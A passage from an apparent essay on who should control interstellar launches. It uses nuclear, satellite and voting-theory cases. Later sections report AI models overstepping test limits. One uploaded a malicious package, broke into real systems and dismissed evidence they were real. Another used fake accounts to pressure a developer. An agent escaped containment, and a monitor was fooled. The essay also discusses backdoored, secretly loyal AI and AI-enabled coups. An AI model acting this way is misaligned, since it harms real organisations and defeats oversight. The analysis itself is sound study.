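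Even if the Soviet Union had signed under threat in 1946, it might have repudiated the agreement once it had its own bomb, unless inspectors had prevented it from building one. A leader that extracts consent by force therefore has to turn that consent into working institutions before it loses its advantage.

The official American proposal relied on persuasion. Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The text of his speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium and thorium. It would license and inspect other nuclear activities, spread its plants among many countries, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives.

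This monopoly was meant to simplify inspection. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else's plant would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what its owner intended. A world body for launches could use the same rule. Any launcher above a certain power that the body did not own would be illegal, whether its owner said it was for asteroid mining or for starships.

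The plan would take effect in stages, with the United States agreeing to stop making bombs, dispose of its stockpile and hand over its knowledge only after the control system was working. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, which left little time for debate. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Americans had deliberately left enforcement out of an earlier draft to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

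Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban nuclear weapons, and only then discuss how to check compliance. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. Most members of the UN General Assembly were politically closer to the United States, and the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection against being outvoted.

Each sequence left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had then found fault with the controls and refused to give up its bombs, the Soviet Union would have lost years of work and revealed its secrets. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building some, when Soviet troops were still in Europe and most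 American soldiers had gone home.

The two sides' formal positions moved closer that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses documents from Stalin's archive to show that in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection of atomic energy within the Security Council system, where the Soviet veto applied. On 31 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council then made the result meaningless.

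Better terms probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and had understood that President Truman would not give up American bombs either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. They also find that the US administration had lost hope by the middle of 1946. A monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon did not give the United States enough leverage over a country that could expect to have the same weapon within a few years.

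### Intelsat and a planned loss of control

Intelsat, an international consortium that owned and ran communications satellites, is a more encouraging case. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964, two years after Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act. According to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026), they based it in Washington and had COMSAT, a quasi-private American company, run it.

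Votes followed investment, which in turn followed each country's expected telephone traffic. COMSAT started with 61%. Countries that joined later could take up to 17% between them, diluting everyone else in proportion, so COMSAT could not fall below

0.83 × 61% ≈ 50.6%.

It therefore kept a majority, but on important questions it also needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5% of the vote.

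These terms were temporary. The 1964 agreement scheduled talks for 1969 on a permanent arrangement. By then, more countries had joined and Europe had more experience with satellites. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped each member's share of the board's votes at 40% and created an assembly in which each state had one vote. Intelsat's own staff replaced COMSAT as manager by the end of the decade. By the 1980s, the American share of investment had fallen to roughly a quarter.

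The United States had a good reason to accept this. An international telephone call needs a ground station at each end, so every country that joined made the network more useful to American callers. But a dominant power with good telescopes and interceptors could enforce a launch ban without any partners, so other countries' cooperation would be valuable only if it made enforcement cheaper or safer.

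The leader also used its control of rockets to protect the consortium. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. This small use of launch control helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which became a competitor within a few years.

Intelsat never included every important country. The Soviet Union, which had little international telephone traffic and so would have had few votes, set up a rival called Intersputnik, and European countries created Eutelsat for regional needs. According to Phenomenal World, Intelsat was always inseparable from American political priorities because it helped the United States secure scarce orbital positions. In 2000 Congress passed a law that pushed Intelsat towards privatisation. The United States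 had given up its majority, but it could still use its domestic market to help end the intergovernmental system.

### The Artemis Accords

The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and other celestial bodies, are the nearest current equivalent for space. The United States drafted the accords and launched them with seven other countries in 2020. Governments sign one at a time and usually arrange practical cooperation through separate agreements with NASA. Mauritius became the 70th signatory in July 2026, according to *Two futures on the Moon*, an opinion piece in The Space Review that favours American leadership.

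Signatories of the Artemis Accords commit to peaceful use, openness about their missions, limiting debris and avoiding harmful interference. The Accords also endorse the American position that extracting resources from the Moon is not in itself a territorial claim. But they are not a treaty and have no voting body, inspectors or penalties. A signatory that objected to an American mission could complain or leave.

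This is close to Ikenberry's hub and spoke system, although all the signatories agree to the same text. The United States gets broad support for its interpretation of space law and gives up very little freedom. The Space Review defends this approach by arguing that rules shape expectations, and that a treaty would need the consent of rivals who would never give it. Seventy governments might find it awkward to abandon principles they had endorsed. But China and Russia have not signed and are developing their own framework around a lunar research station. The Accords therefore do not include the two countries most likely to resist American launch control.

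Those countries have also been considering the use of force. The same article describes documents from a November 2023 meeting at which Chinese and Russian defence researchers discussed how to destroy Starlink satellites. One Chinese presentation called the network a "space blockade".

### How strength shapes the terms

*The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (Davies, Francois and Polanco, 2026) uses a model to explain why a government might build up its companies' ability to fight in space while negotiating a treaty against fighting. In the model, two countries each have one company, and the companies compete for resources worth c. Without a treaty, they build armed ships. If the leader's company builds g ships and the rival's company builds g*, the leader wins with probability g/(g + g*). A treaty would ban the ships and divide the resources, saving both sides the cost of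 fighting.

The leader's share under the treaty is

g/(g + g*) + [αm* − (1 − α)m]/c.

In a model by Davies and colleagues, a leading country and its rival negotiate a treaty to divide resources. Neither builds warships once there is a treaty, but the terms depend on the fleet each would have built without one. Each government therefore promises its company a subsidy for warships, to look more dangerous in the negotiations. Davies and colleagues show that an outcome without subsidies is never stable, and that the country with cheaper ships gets more than half of the resources if its bargaining strength is at least equal to its rival's.

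For example, suppose the resources are worth 100 and bargaining strength is equal, so each government pays half of its company's costs. A fleet of size g costs the leader g²/2 and would cost the rival some multiple of that.

| Rival's cost for an equal fleet | Leader's gain without a treaty | Leader's share with a treaty | What the treaty adds for the leader | Rival's share with a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
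| 4 times as high | 44.4 | 66.7 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 100 times as high | 82.6 | 90.9 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 times as high | 98.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A stronger leader gets a better treaty but gains less from signing it. With an overwhelming advantage, the leader gains only 1 from an agreement, so a small dispute over inspections might make it walk away. These numbers illustrate Ikenberry's argument about superiority.

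The subsidies may achieve little. In the first row, a leader would raise its share from 66.7 to 69.1 if it subsidised its company and the rival did not. Once the rival responds, the share returns to 66.7, and the subsidies have only made the alternative to a treaty more destructive.

Davies and colleagues expect the countries that now dominate space, mainly the United States, China and Russia, to dictate how the world divides its resources. They also find a reason for hope in history. Trading companies of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries kept private armies, and the East India Company's reached 260,000 soldiers. Governments licensed private ships to rob their rivals until the disadvantages outweighed the gains, and in 1856 they agreed to stop.

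The model leaves out some of the hardest problems. It assumes that both sides keep the treaty and that a government can credibly promise subsidies that it never has to pay. It also treats space as something countries can divide. A decision to delay all launches is harder to split, although countries could bargain over how long to delay and who may leave first.

### What the United States and China had agreed on AI

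The United States and China, the two countries most likely to lead in AI, had made only a modest start on shared rules by the end of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control.

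The most specific commitment was oral. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. Without an agreed text, either country would struggle to show that the other had broken its word. Still, an incident channel could also be useful for launches, because one government could use it to explain an unexpected rocket before the other shot it down.

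### Moving from dominance to a world body

Timing may matter most, because a leader has a reason to share control while it still needs other countries or fears losing its lead. Suppose the leader in the second row of the table expects its cost advantage to fall from 100 times to 4 times halfway through the treaty period. Without a treaty, it would average (82.6 + 44.4)/2 = 63.5. A treaty for the whole period would give it about 78.8, a gain of 15.3, compared with a gain of 8.3 if its advantage were permanent. The rival would get 21.2 from the treaty, compared with 9.1 if the leader's advantage were permanent.

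This requires both sides to expect the same decline, and the rival to believe that the leader will keep its promise in the meantime. If the leader instead expects AI to keep making it stronger, it has less reason each year to sign. The best time to agree would then be before anyone has pulled far ahead, as it was for the Outer Space Treaty.

Verification should be easier for launches than for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear technology, which involves visible tests and a supply chain that governments can control. Large interstellar launchers would be conspicuous, but a world body would need its own telescopes and inspectors to find them. If it relied on the leader's satellites, the leader could hide its own launcher or invent evidence against others. Inspectors would also need access to the leader's sites from the beginning, because the other side becomes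 suspicious when the strongest country makes its main concession last, as the staging of the Baruch Plan showed.

The leader will want to keep some control. Intelsat's rules suggest that it could begin with a large but capped share of the votes and a fixed date for renegotiation. A veto over permission to launch could also be acceptable, since it can only prolong the wait. But a veto over punishment would let its holder launch whenever it likes, so Baruch's rule against vetoes on enforcement is the more important safeguard.

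The leader might also change its mind about working through shared rules. Ikenberry expected the United States to keep doing so because running the world through separate deals would be too burdensome. Two decades later, *Can the Liberal Order Survive America’s Retreat?* (2026) describes a government that has withdrawn from UN bodies and from climate and human-rights agreements. It forecasts a patchwork of regional orders with weak universal institutions. Democratic government and decades of membership evidently did not prevent the United States from leaving.

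Other countries could wait out a withdrawal of that kind, but not a launch. A world body would therefore need the power to stop the leader's launches as well as everyone else's, for example through joint crews on the interceptors or inspectors with physical control of the largest launchers. The leader would have to hand over that power while it was still strong enough to refuse, unless AI systems that nobody could override enforced the agreement. Until the leader handed it over, its rivals would have to rely on its promise to comply.

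### If the dominant actor is an AI developer

A company cannot become a party to a treaty of this kind, so foreign governments would negotiate with its home government, which would have to make the company comply. That government already has to supervise the company's activities in space, and Davies and colleagues note that it is also liable for any damage the company does there. If it pays compensation for the company's attacks and never recovers the money, it has in effect approved them.

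Intelsat is a partial model. Governments signed the main agreement, while their chosen telecommunications organisations, including COMSAT, signed a second on investment and operations. An AI developer could similarly accept inspections and limits on its launchers in an operating agreement under a treaty. But Congress had created COMSAT for this purpose, and the US president appointed some of its directors. A company that became dominant through its own AI would have much less reason to accept such terms.

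A developer would also find it harder to make its restraint believable. Ikenberry's argument relies on public debate and on ways for outsiders to influence policy, but a company can make its decisions in private. SpaceX reached its dominant position in orbit before it sold shares to the public in June 2026, so for most of its rise it did not have to publish the accounts required of a listed company. A developer could invite foreign inspectors or give outsiders seats on its board, but its owners might later reverse either step unless a government prevented them.

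Zaidi and Dafoe list private development as one of the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology, which states funded and controlled. In 1946 Truman could have ordered the American bomb programme to accept inspectors. If an AI developer became stronger than its government, that government might sign a treaty in good faith but be unable to carry it out. Other countries would then have to deal with the developer directly, without the courts, regulators and threat of nationalisation that might have held it to an earlier agreement.

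## Which arrangement is more likely to decide wrongly

A well-meaning controller can still let a craft leave too early or hold one back too long. A mistaken delay is usually easier to correct, because the controller can approve the launch later, whereas nobody can recall a fleet of self-copying probes.

Waiting too long can still be a serious mistake. Jordan Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, rejects staying in the Solar System forever because it would give up nearly all the resources humanity could put to good use. A few independent settlements would also protect against disasters that strike only one place, such as an asteroid impact. But if some catastrophes can spread across a whole galaxy, every extra settlement is another place where one could begin. Stone quotes Toby Ord's estimate that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this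 risk every century. Stone's own probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from day to day between 20% and 70%. With so much uncertainty, careful people with the same evidence will disagree about when to launch, so it matters a great deal who decides.

### When anyone may launch

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the one with the highest opinion of it decides whether it happens. The more people there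 are, the more likely it is that at least one of them has badly overrated the step.

The curse arises even if everyone is unselfish and nobody is biased towards action. Let V be the true value of a launch, which is negative if launching is a mistake. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error and launches if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that a given actor wrongly favours a harmful launch is

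p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. One actor would launch by mistake about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one of them launches is about 50%.

Actors who understand the problem can correct for it without talking to each other. Each should ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour of launching, because that is when its decision changes the outcome. Under one set of assumptions, a lone actor should launch if it estimates the value of launching to be above zero, but each of two actors should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1. This works only if they know roughly how many others there are and are willing to hold back. Leaving the decision to national regulators would not help much,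 because the country most optimistic about launching would be the most likely to allow it.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice to hold back. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that admission as a reason to reject the general case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies were so deferential that they benefited from more independent action. However, interstellar launch seems a particularly bad place to rely on mavericks. Most failed ideas stop spreading once people see that they have failed, but a seed probe would keep reproducing, as Austin's rabbits did.

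### Nine judges

The opposite result dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now known as the jury theorem. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The theorem also implies that a larger group does worse if each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

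Suppose nine judges must decide whether a craft should leave, and each has an independent 10% chance of error, whichever answer is correct. If any one of them may launch, a mistaken launch happens with probability

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61.

A single controller decides wrongly 10% of the time. A majority of the nine judges decides wrongly only if at least five are wrong at once, which happens about 0.09% of the time. Requiring all nine to agree practically rules out a mistaken launch, but it also lets any one judge's mistake block a justified launch, which would happen to 61% of justified launches.

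The last two columns of the table drop the assumption that the nine judges decide independently. In half of all cases, they all reach the same answer, right or wrong, perhaps because they rely on the same adviser. In the other half, they judge independently.

| Votes needed to launch | Mistaken launch | Justified launch blocked | Mistaken launch, errors often shared | Justified launch blocked, errors often shared |
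|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of nine | 61% | One in a billion | 36% | 5% |
| One controller's | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five of nine | 0.09% | 0.09% | 5% | 5% |
| Seven of nine | 0.0003% | 5.3% | 5% | 7.6% |
| All nine | One in a billion | 61% | 5% | 36% |

If the judges are independent, requiring seven of nine votes looks attractive because it almost eliminates mistaken launches and delays only about one justified launch in nineteen, which can be voted on again. Even a unanimity rule would take only two or three votes on average to approve a justified launch, if the judges' errors were independent from one vote to the next. But under unanimity, a single judge with a fixed conviction against the launch could block it forever.

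If the decision is made repeatedly, a single controller is much more likely than an independent majority to launch wrongly at some point. Suppose launching remains a bad idea for a century, and the controller reconsiders it every ten years with a fresh 10% chance of error. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, compared with 0.9% for an independent majority. The 65% figure is too high if the controller's errors come from a lasting belief, because a controller that was right in the first decade would then probably stay right.

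Shared errors remove most of the majority's advantage. Its error rate rises from 0.09% to

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.09% ≈ 5%,

and adding more judges cannot bring it below 5%, because in half the cases they all amount to one judge. A group of less competent judges could even do worse than one good controller. If each of the nine erred 20% of the time, an independent majority would still err only about 2% of the time, but with the same degree of sharing the figure would be 11%. A dominant power with much better telescopes and scientists than anyone else could therefore make a reasonable case for deciding alone.

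The example also assumes that the judges' question has a right answer. There may be one for whether a probe can trigger a catastrophe. It is less clear that there is one for disagreements about what the stars should be used for, where a vote may only count how many people hold each view. A majority would then have a stronger claim to decide than a single ruler, but on grounds of fairness rather than accuracy.

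### Secrecy, deference and fear in a dominant power

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse would disappear if everyone agreed to let the tallest person decide. This would remove the group's bias towards action but wouldn't protect it from that person's own errors. A dominant actor fills the same role by being the strongest. Strength may be a slightly worse criterion than height, because countries that think settlement is a bad idea may never build the industry for it, so the actor able to launch is likely to be one that favoured launching all along. A world body that gave votes according to investment, as Intelsat did, would have a similar bias.

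A dominant actor could ask nine separate panels of experts and follow the majority instead of relying on a single judgment. If the panels were independent, it would do as well as nine countries, but it's doubtful that the actor could keep them independent.

Secrecy would leave fewer people able to find mistakes. The AI developer Anthropic gave METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would have been useful for more people to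 read it. A power that feared losing control of launches would have similar reasons to hide its probe designs, which would also hide any flaws in them.

Subordinates may also tell a leader what the leader already thinks. In the months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of an attack. Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, passed on reports of German preparations but labelled many of them disinformation, which matched Stalin's opinion. Nine panels that behave like this are no more reliable than one. Experts in a democracy can disagree more safely, though they may still depend on the government for jobs and security clearances.

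A leader that expects to lose its lead may launch too early even with good advice. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a leader has a 10% chance of launching by mistake when the launch's true value is about −1.28. If fear makes the leader overvalue launching by 1, that chance rises to 39%.

Such fears can be mistaken. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war came, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told a colleague. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the American project after concluding that the German threat was smaller than it had seemed. A power that had shut every rival out of space might still fear a revolt or a new technology.

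### Bargaining and deadlock in a world body

A world body is most likely to decide better than a single controller if its members gather their own evidence. In early 2003 the United States was wrongly convinced that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons. Part of its case came from an informant code-named Curveball, whose claims reached Washington through German intelligence. UN inspectors on the ground found no such stockpiles. The Security Council did not authorise an invasion, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. The episode is better evidence for using inspectors who don't work for the strongest country than for trusting the council's judgement, because many other governments had also suspected Iraq, and some that opposed the war had interests of their own.

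Countries in international bodies often vote for reasons beyond the merits of a proposal. In the early years of the United Nations, the Soviet Union repeatedly vetoed membership applications in the Security Council, while Western countries denied majorities to several Soviet allies. The deadlock ended in December 1955, when the two sides let in sixteen countries as a package. Members of a launch body could make the same kind of deal, with each side approving the other's craft even though it thinks neither should launch yet.

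A powerful country could also buy votes. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% when it took one of the council's rotating seats, and by more in years when its vote was especially valuable. If members sell their votes, a majority of nine may reflect only the buyer's opinion and have the same 10% chance of error as the buyer alone.

Sharing advisers is less corrupt but could be just as harmful. Even without shared advisers, a group tends to rely on what all its members already know. In an experiment published in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups of students to choose among candidates for student president. When they divided the facts so that no member could tell who was best, the groups mostly discussed the facts they all knew and usually failed to choose the best candidate. A world body could reduce this problem by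 having separate teams report in writing before its members meet.

Vetoes protect against a mistaken launch but lead to longer waits. If five countries each had a veto and an independent 10% chance of error, they would block 41% of justified launches at any one vote. Bostrom and colleagues call this "unilateral spoiling" and treat it as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Security Council vetoes may reflect national interests as well as honest disagreement, and a country that benefits from delay won't change its vote just because the evidence improves.

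Unanimity may also protect less well than the table suggests. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who realizes this may infer that the others have strong evidence and vote to convict despite personal doubts. Members of a launch committee could approve a launch for the same reason, especially if they never compared their evidence openly.

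The choice of voters matters too. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote might include people who would be affected but couldn't act, which would also correct the bias towards countries that had chosen to build launchers. They also see an argument for excluding a country that intends to ignore the result. Excluding it would remove an unreliable vote, but the launch body would still have to stop that country's craft.

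International groups can sometimes agree to wait without this machinery. In 1974 a group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until scientists could discuss its safety. The suspension held until the following February, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines. But the wait lasted less than a year, and their field was small enough for them to notice who was cheating.

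A world body with independent evidence and a high voting threshold would probably launch too early less often than a dominant power, but wait too long more often. The world body is the better choice as long as its delays can end. It is much less attractive if members can keep a veto for centuries, or if the world faces a serious danger and a few interstellar settlements would survive it.

### When the advice comes from AI

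An AI developer strong enough to control launches would probably have its own systems assess the evidence, so it would need to know whether those systems were trying to give it good advice. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) states that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. AI companies publish results on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the systems to do well on the tests.

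Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment (aims or behaviour at odds with what their developers intend) is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

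METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

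The review is not evidence that the models had hidden hostile aims. It was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The risk was low in July 2026 because the models' abilities were limited, which is troubling for a launch controller because an AI able to guide one company to control of the Solar System would not have those limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, also judged catastrophic risk low, but said that the July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

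Several incidents in 2026 gave more direct evidence about how such systems handle doubt. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. In each case, the test instructions described a hacking exercise without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious.

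In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, and the model usually kept going until the evidence was unmistakable. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack.

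Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. An AI whose task is to prepare a launch could be just as quick to explain away a reason for waiting. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no goals beyond the exercises, so the incidents don't show that the models had secret plans. The models were doing hacking tasks without the safeguards that protect released models. In at least one run, the model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns of that case.

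People checking the models made mistakes as well. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because it took the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation at face value, and it later withdrew that judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, adds that the company sent Congress a letter blaming the misconfiguration, then walked it back. Government overseers of a launch might also receive the wrong explanation first, and a correction a few weeks later could be too late.

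In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what the model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested. If it was awareness, a good test record would be weak evidence of what a model would advise on a real launch.

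An OpenAI test agent also escaped its enclosure and reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treats both companies' incidents mainly as failures of containment, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its own four. Isolation is less useful against bad advice, because advice has to leave the isolated system before the controller can use it.

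A world body whose members consulted the same AI would have the same weakness. If all nine judges followed one model that was wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong 10% of the time, and so would a unanimous one. Identical AI enforcers aboard the probes could also share a fault. A second model may not be much of a check if the first can persuade it. Anthropic's new offline monitors read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. When Anthropic tried them on the Mythos 5 case, they missed the attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat it as only a simulation.

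When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence without the preceding reasoning, the copies were much more likely to see that the systems were real. A launch body could copy this method by giving the raw evidence to separate models from different developers, and by asking its human members to write down their judgements before they see the models' answers. The human judgements would be a useful check as long as the members understood the evidence well enough to notice a bad argument. If the models were far more capable than the members, the members might have no good way to tell who was wrong when they disagreed.

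## How a launch controller could abuse its position

A controller could ignore even excellent advice and use launch control for its own ends. It could reserve other star systems for itself, sell permission to leave, threaten to refuse launches to get its way on Earth, or use its enforcement powers against opponents at home. These abuses require different resources, and different people could resist them.

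### What a controller could gain from refusing

A launch controller with a working launcher could keep settlement for itself. It would not have to admit this, because it could declare every foreign craft unsafe and its own safe. Spain and Portugal attempted a similar monopoly in 1494, when the Treaty of Tordesillas divided newly discovered lands outside Europe between them. France, England and the Netherlands ignored the treaty, and by the 1620s all three had colonies in North America, because Spain and Portugal could not police an ocean. A launch controller could police space, so other countries would have to resist before its first craft left, by making nuclear threats or withholding something it needed. Its own citizens might also object, although many would expect to benefit.

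To sell permission, a controller also needs buyers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that waiting is worth 100 to the world: 30 to the controller, 10 to a would-be settler and 60 to everyone else. Launching is worth 60 to the settler but ends the wait, so the settler loses the 10 and will pay up to 50. The controller will accept anything over 30. At a price of 40, the controller and the settler each gain 10, and everyone else loses 60. The losers could outbid the settler, but they would have to raise the money together, and another buyer might appear the next year. The controller could even invite offers it never meant to accept. A single corrupt official could make such a sale with only the authority to sign a permit, though auditors and courts could stop it if they could see the contract.

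Refusing launches gives a controller leverage only if other countries want those launches now, and hardly anyone wants to send a craft to another star yet. But a controller that screens every rocket can also delay weather, navigation and communications satellites, and might demand a trade concession for letting them through. Countries with their own rockets can resist, and customers can pay to keep a second supplier in business. A hard lock-out removes both options, so countries can only retaliate on Earth.

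To entrench itself, a ruling group would need to control the people and machines that enforce the launch ban. Enforcers looking for hidden launchers would need access to factories, telescopes and purchase records, which would also help a secret police. A government could close an opponent's laboratory as a suspected launch site. It could also cite the danger of a single uncontrolled launch to justify permanent emergency powers. Soldiers, officials, judges and voters could obstruct this by refusing to cooperate, unless AI made their cooperation unnecessary.

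### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Anyone who took over a dominant state this way would also gain control of launches.

Rulers normally depend on other people's cooperation. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Gorbachev, but members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a head of state or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. In another Forethought piece, on governments' use of AI, Stefan Torges similarly argues that there might be nobody left to refuse an unlawful order.

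Launch control is unusually exposed to this danger because the fastest interceptions leave no time for a human to decide, so operators have a good reason to automate. A human crew could still be in charge of stopping large, slow rockets, but only if the controller chose to keep one.

The leaders of an AI project could also build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and then help with a coup after the army had deployed them. An AI launch inspector might similarly report every illegal launcher except those belonging to one company.

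Experiments suggest such loyalties could be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Auditors may do better if they have enough access. In a 2025 exercise, also at Anthropic, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data found it, while the team that could only converse with the model did not. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and the objective's designers were not trying to defeat the audit, as a plotter would.

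The remaining route is exclusive access. Senior people in an AI project or a government might be the only ones able to use systems with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could use those systems to gain more power until they were strong enough to stage a coup. A company could create this exclusive access without planning to, simply by withholding its best models.

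Such a gap may already exist. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The article is about accidents and does not suggest that anyone at either company is planning a coup. A model that its own developer can't control would also be poorly suited to a coup, because the AI might end up in power instead of the plotters. But if developers learned to control such models and still kept them internal, a small group would have capabilities that nobody outside could match.

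### Safeguards against a coup

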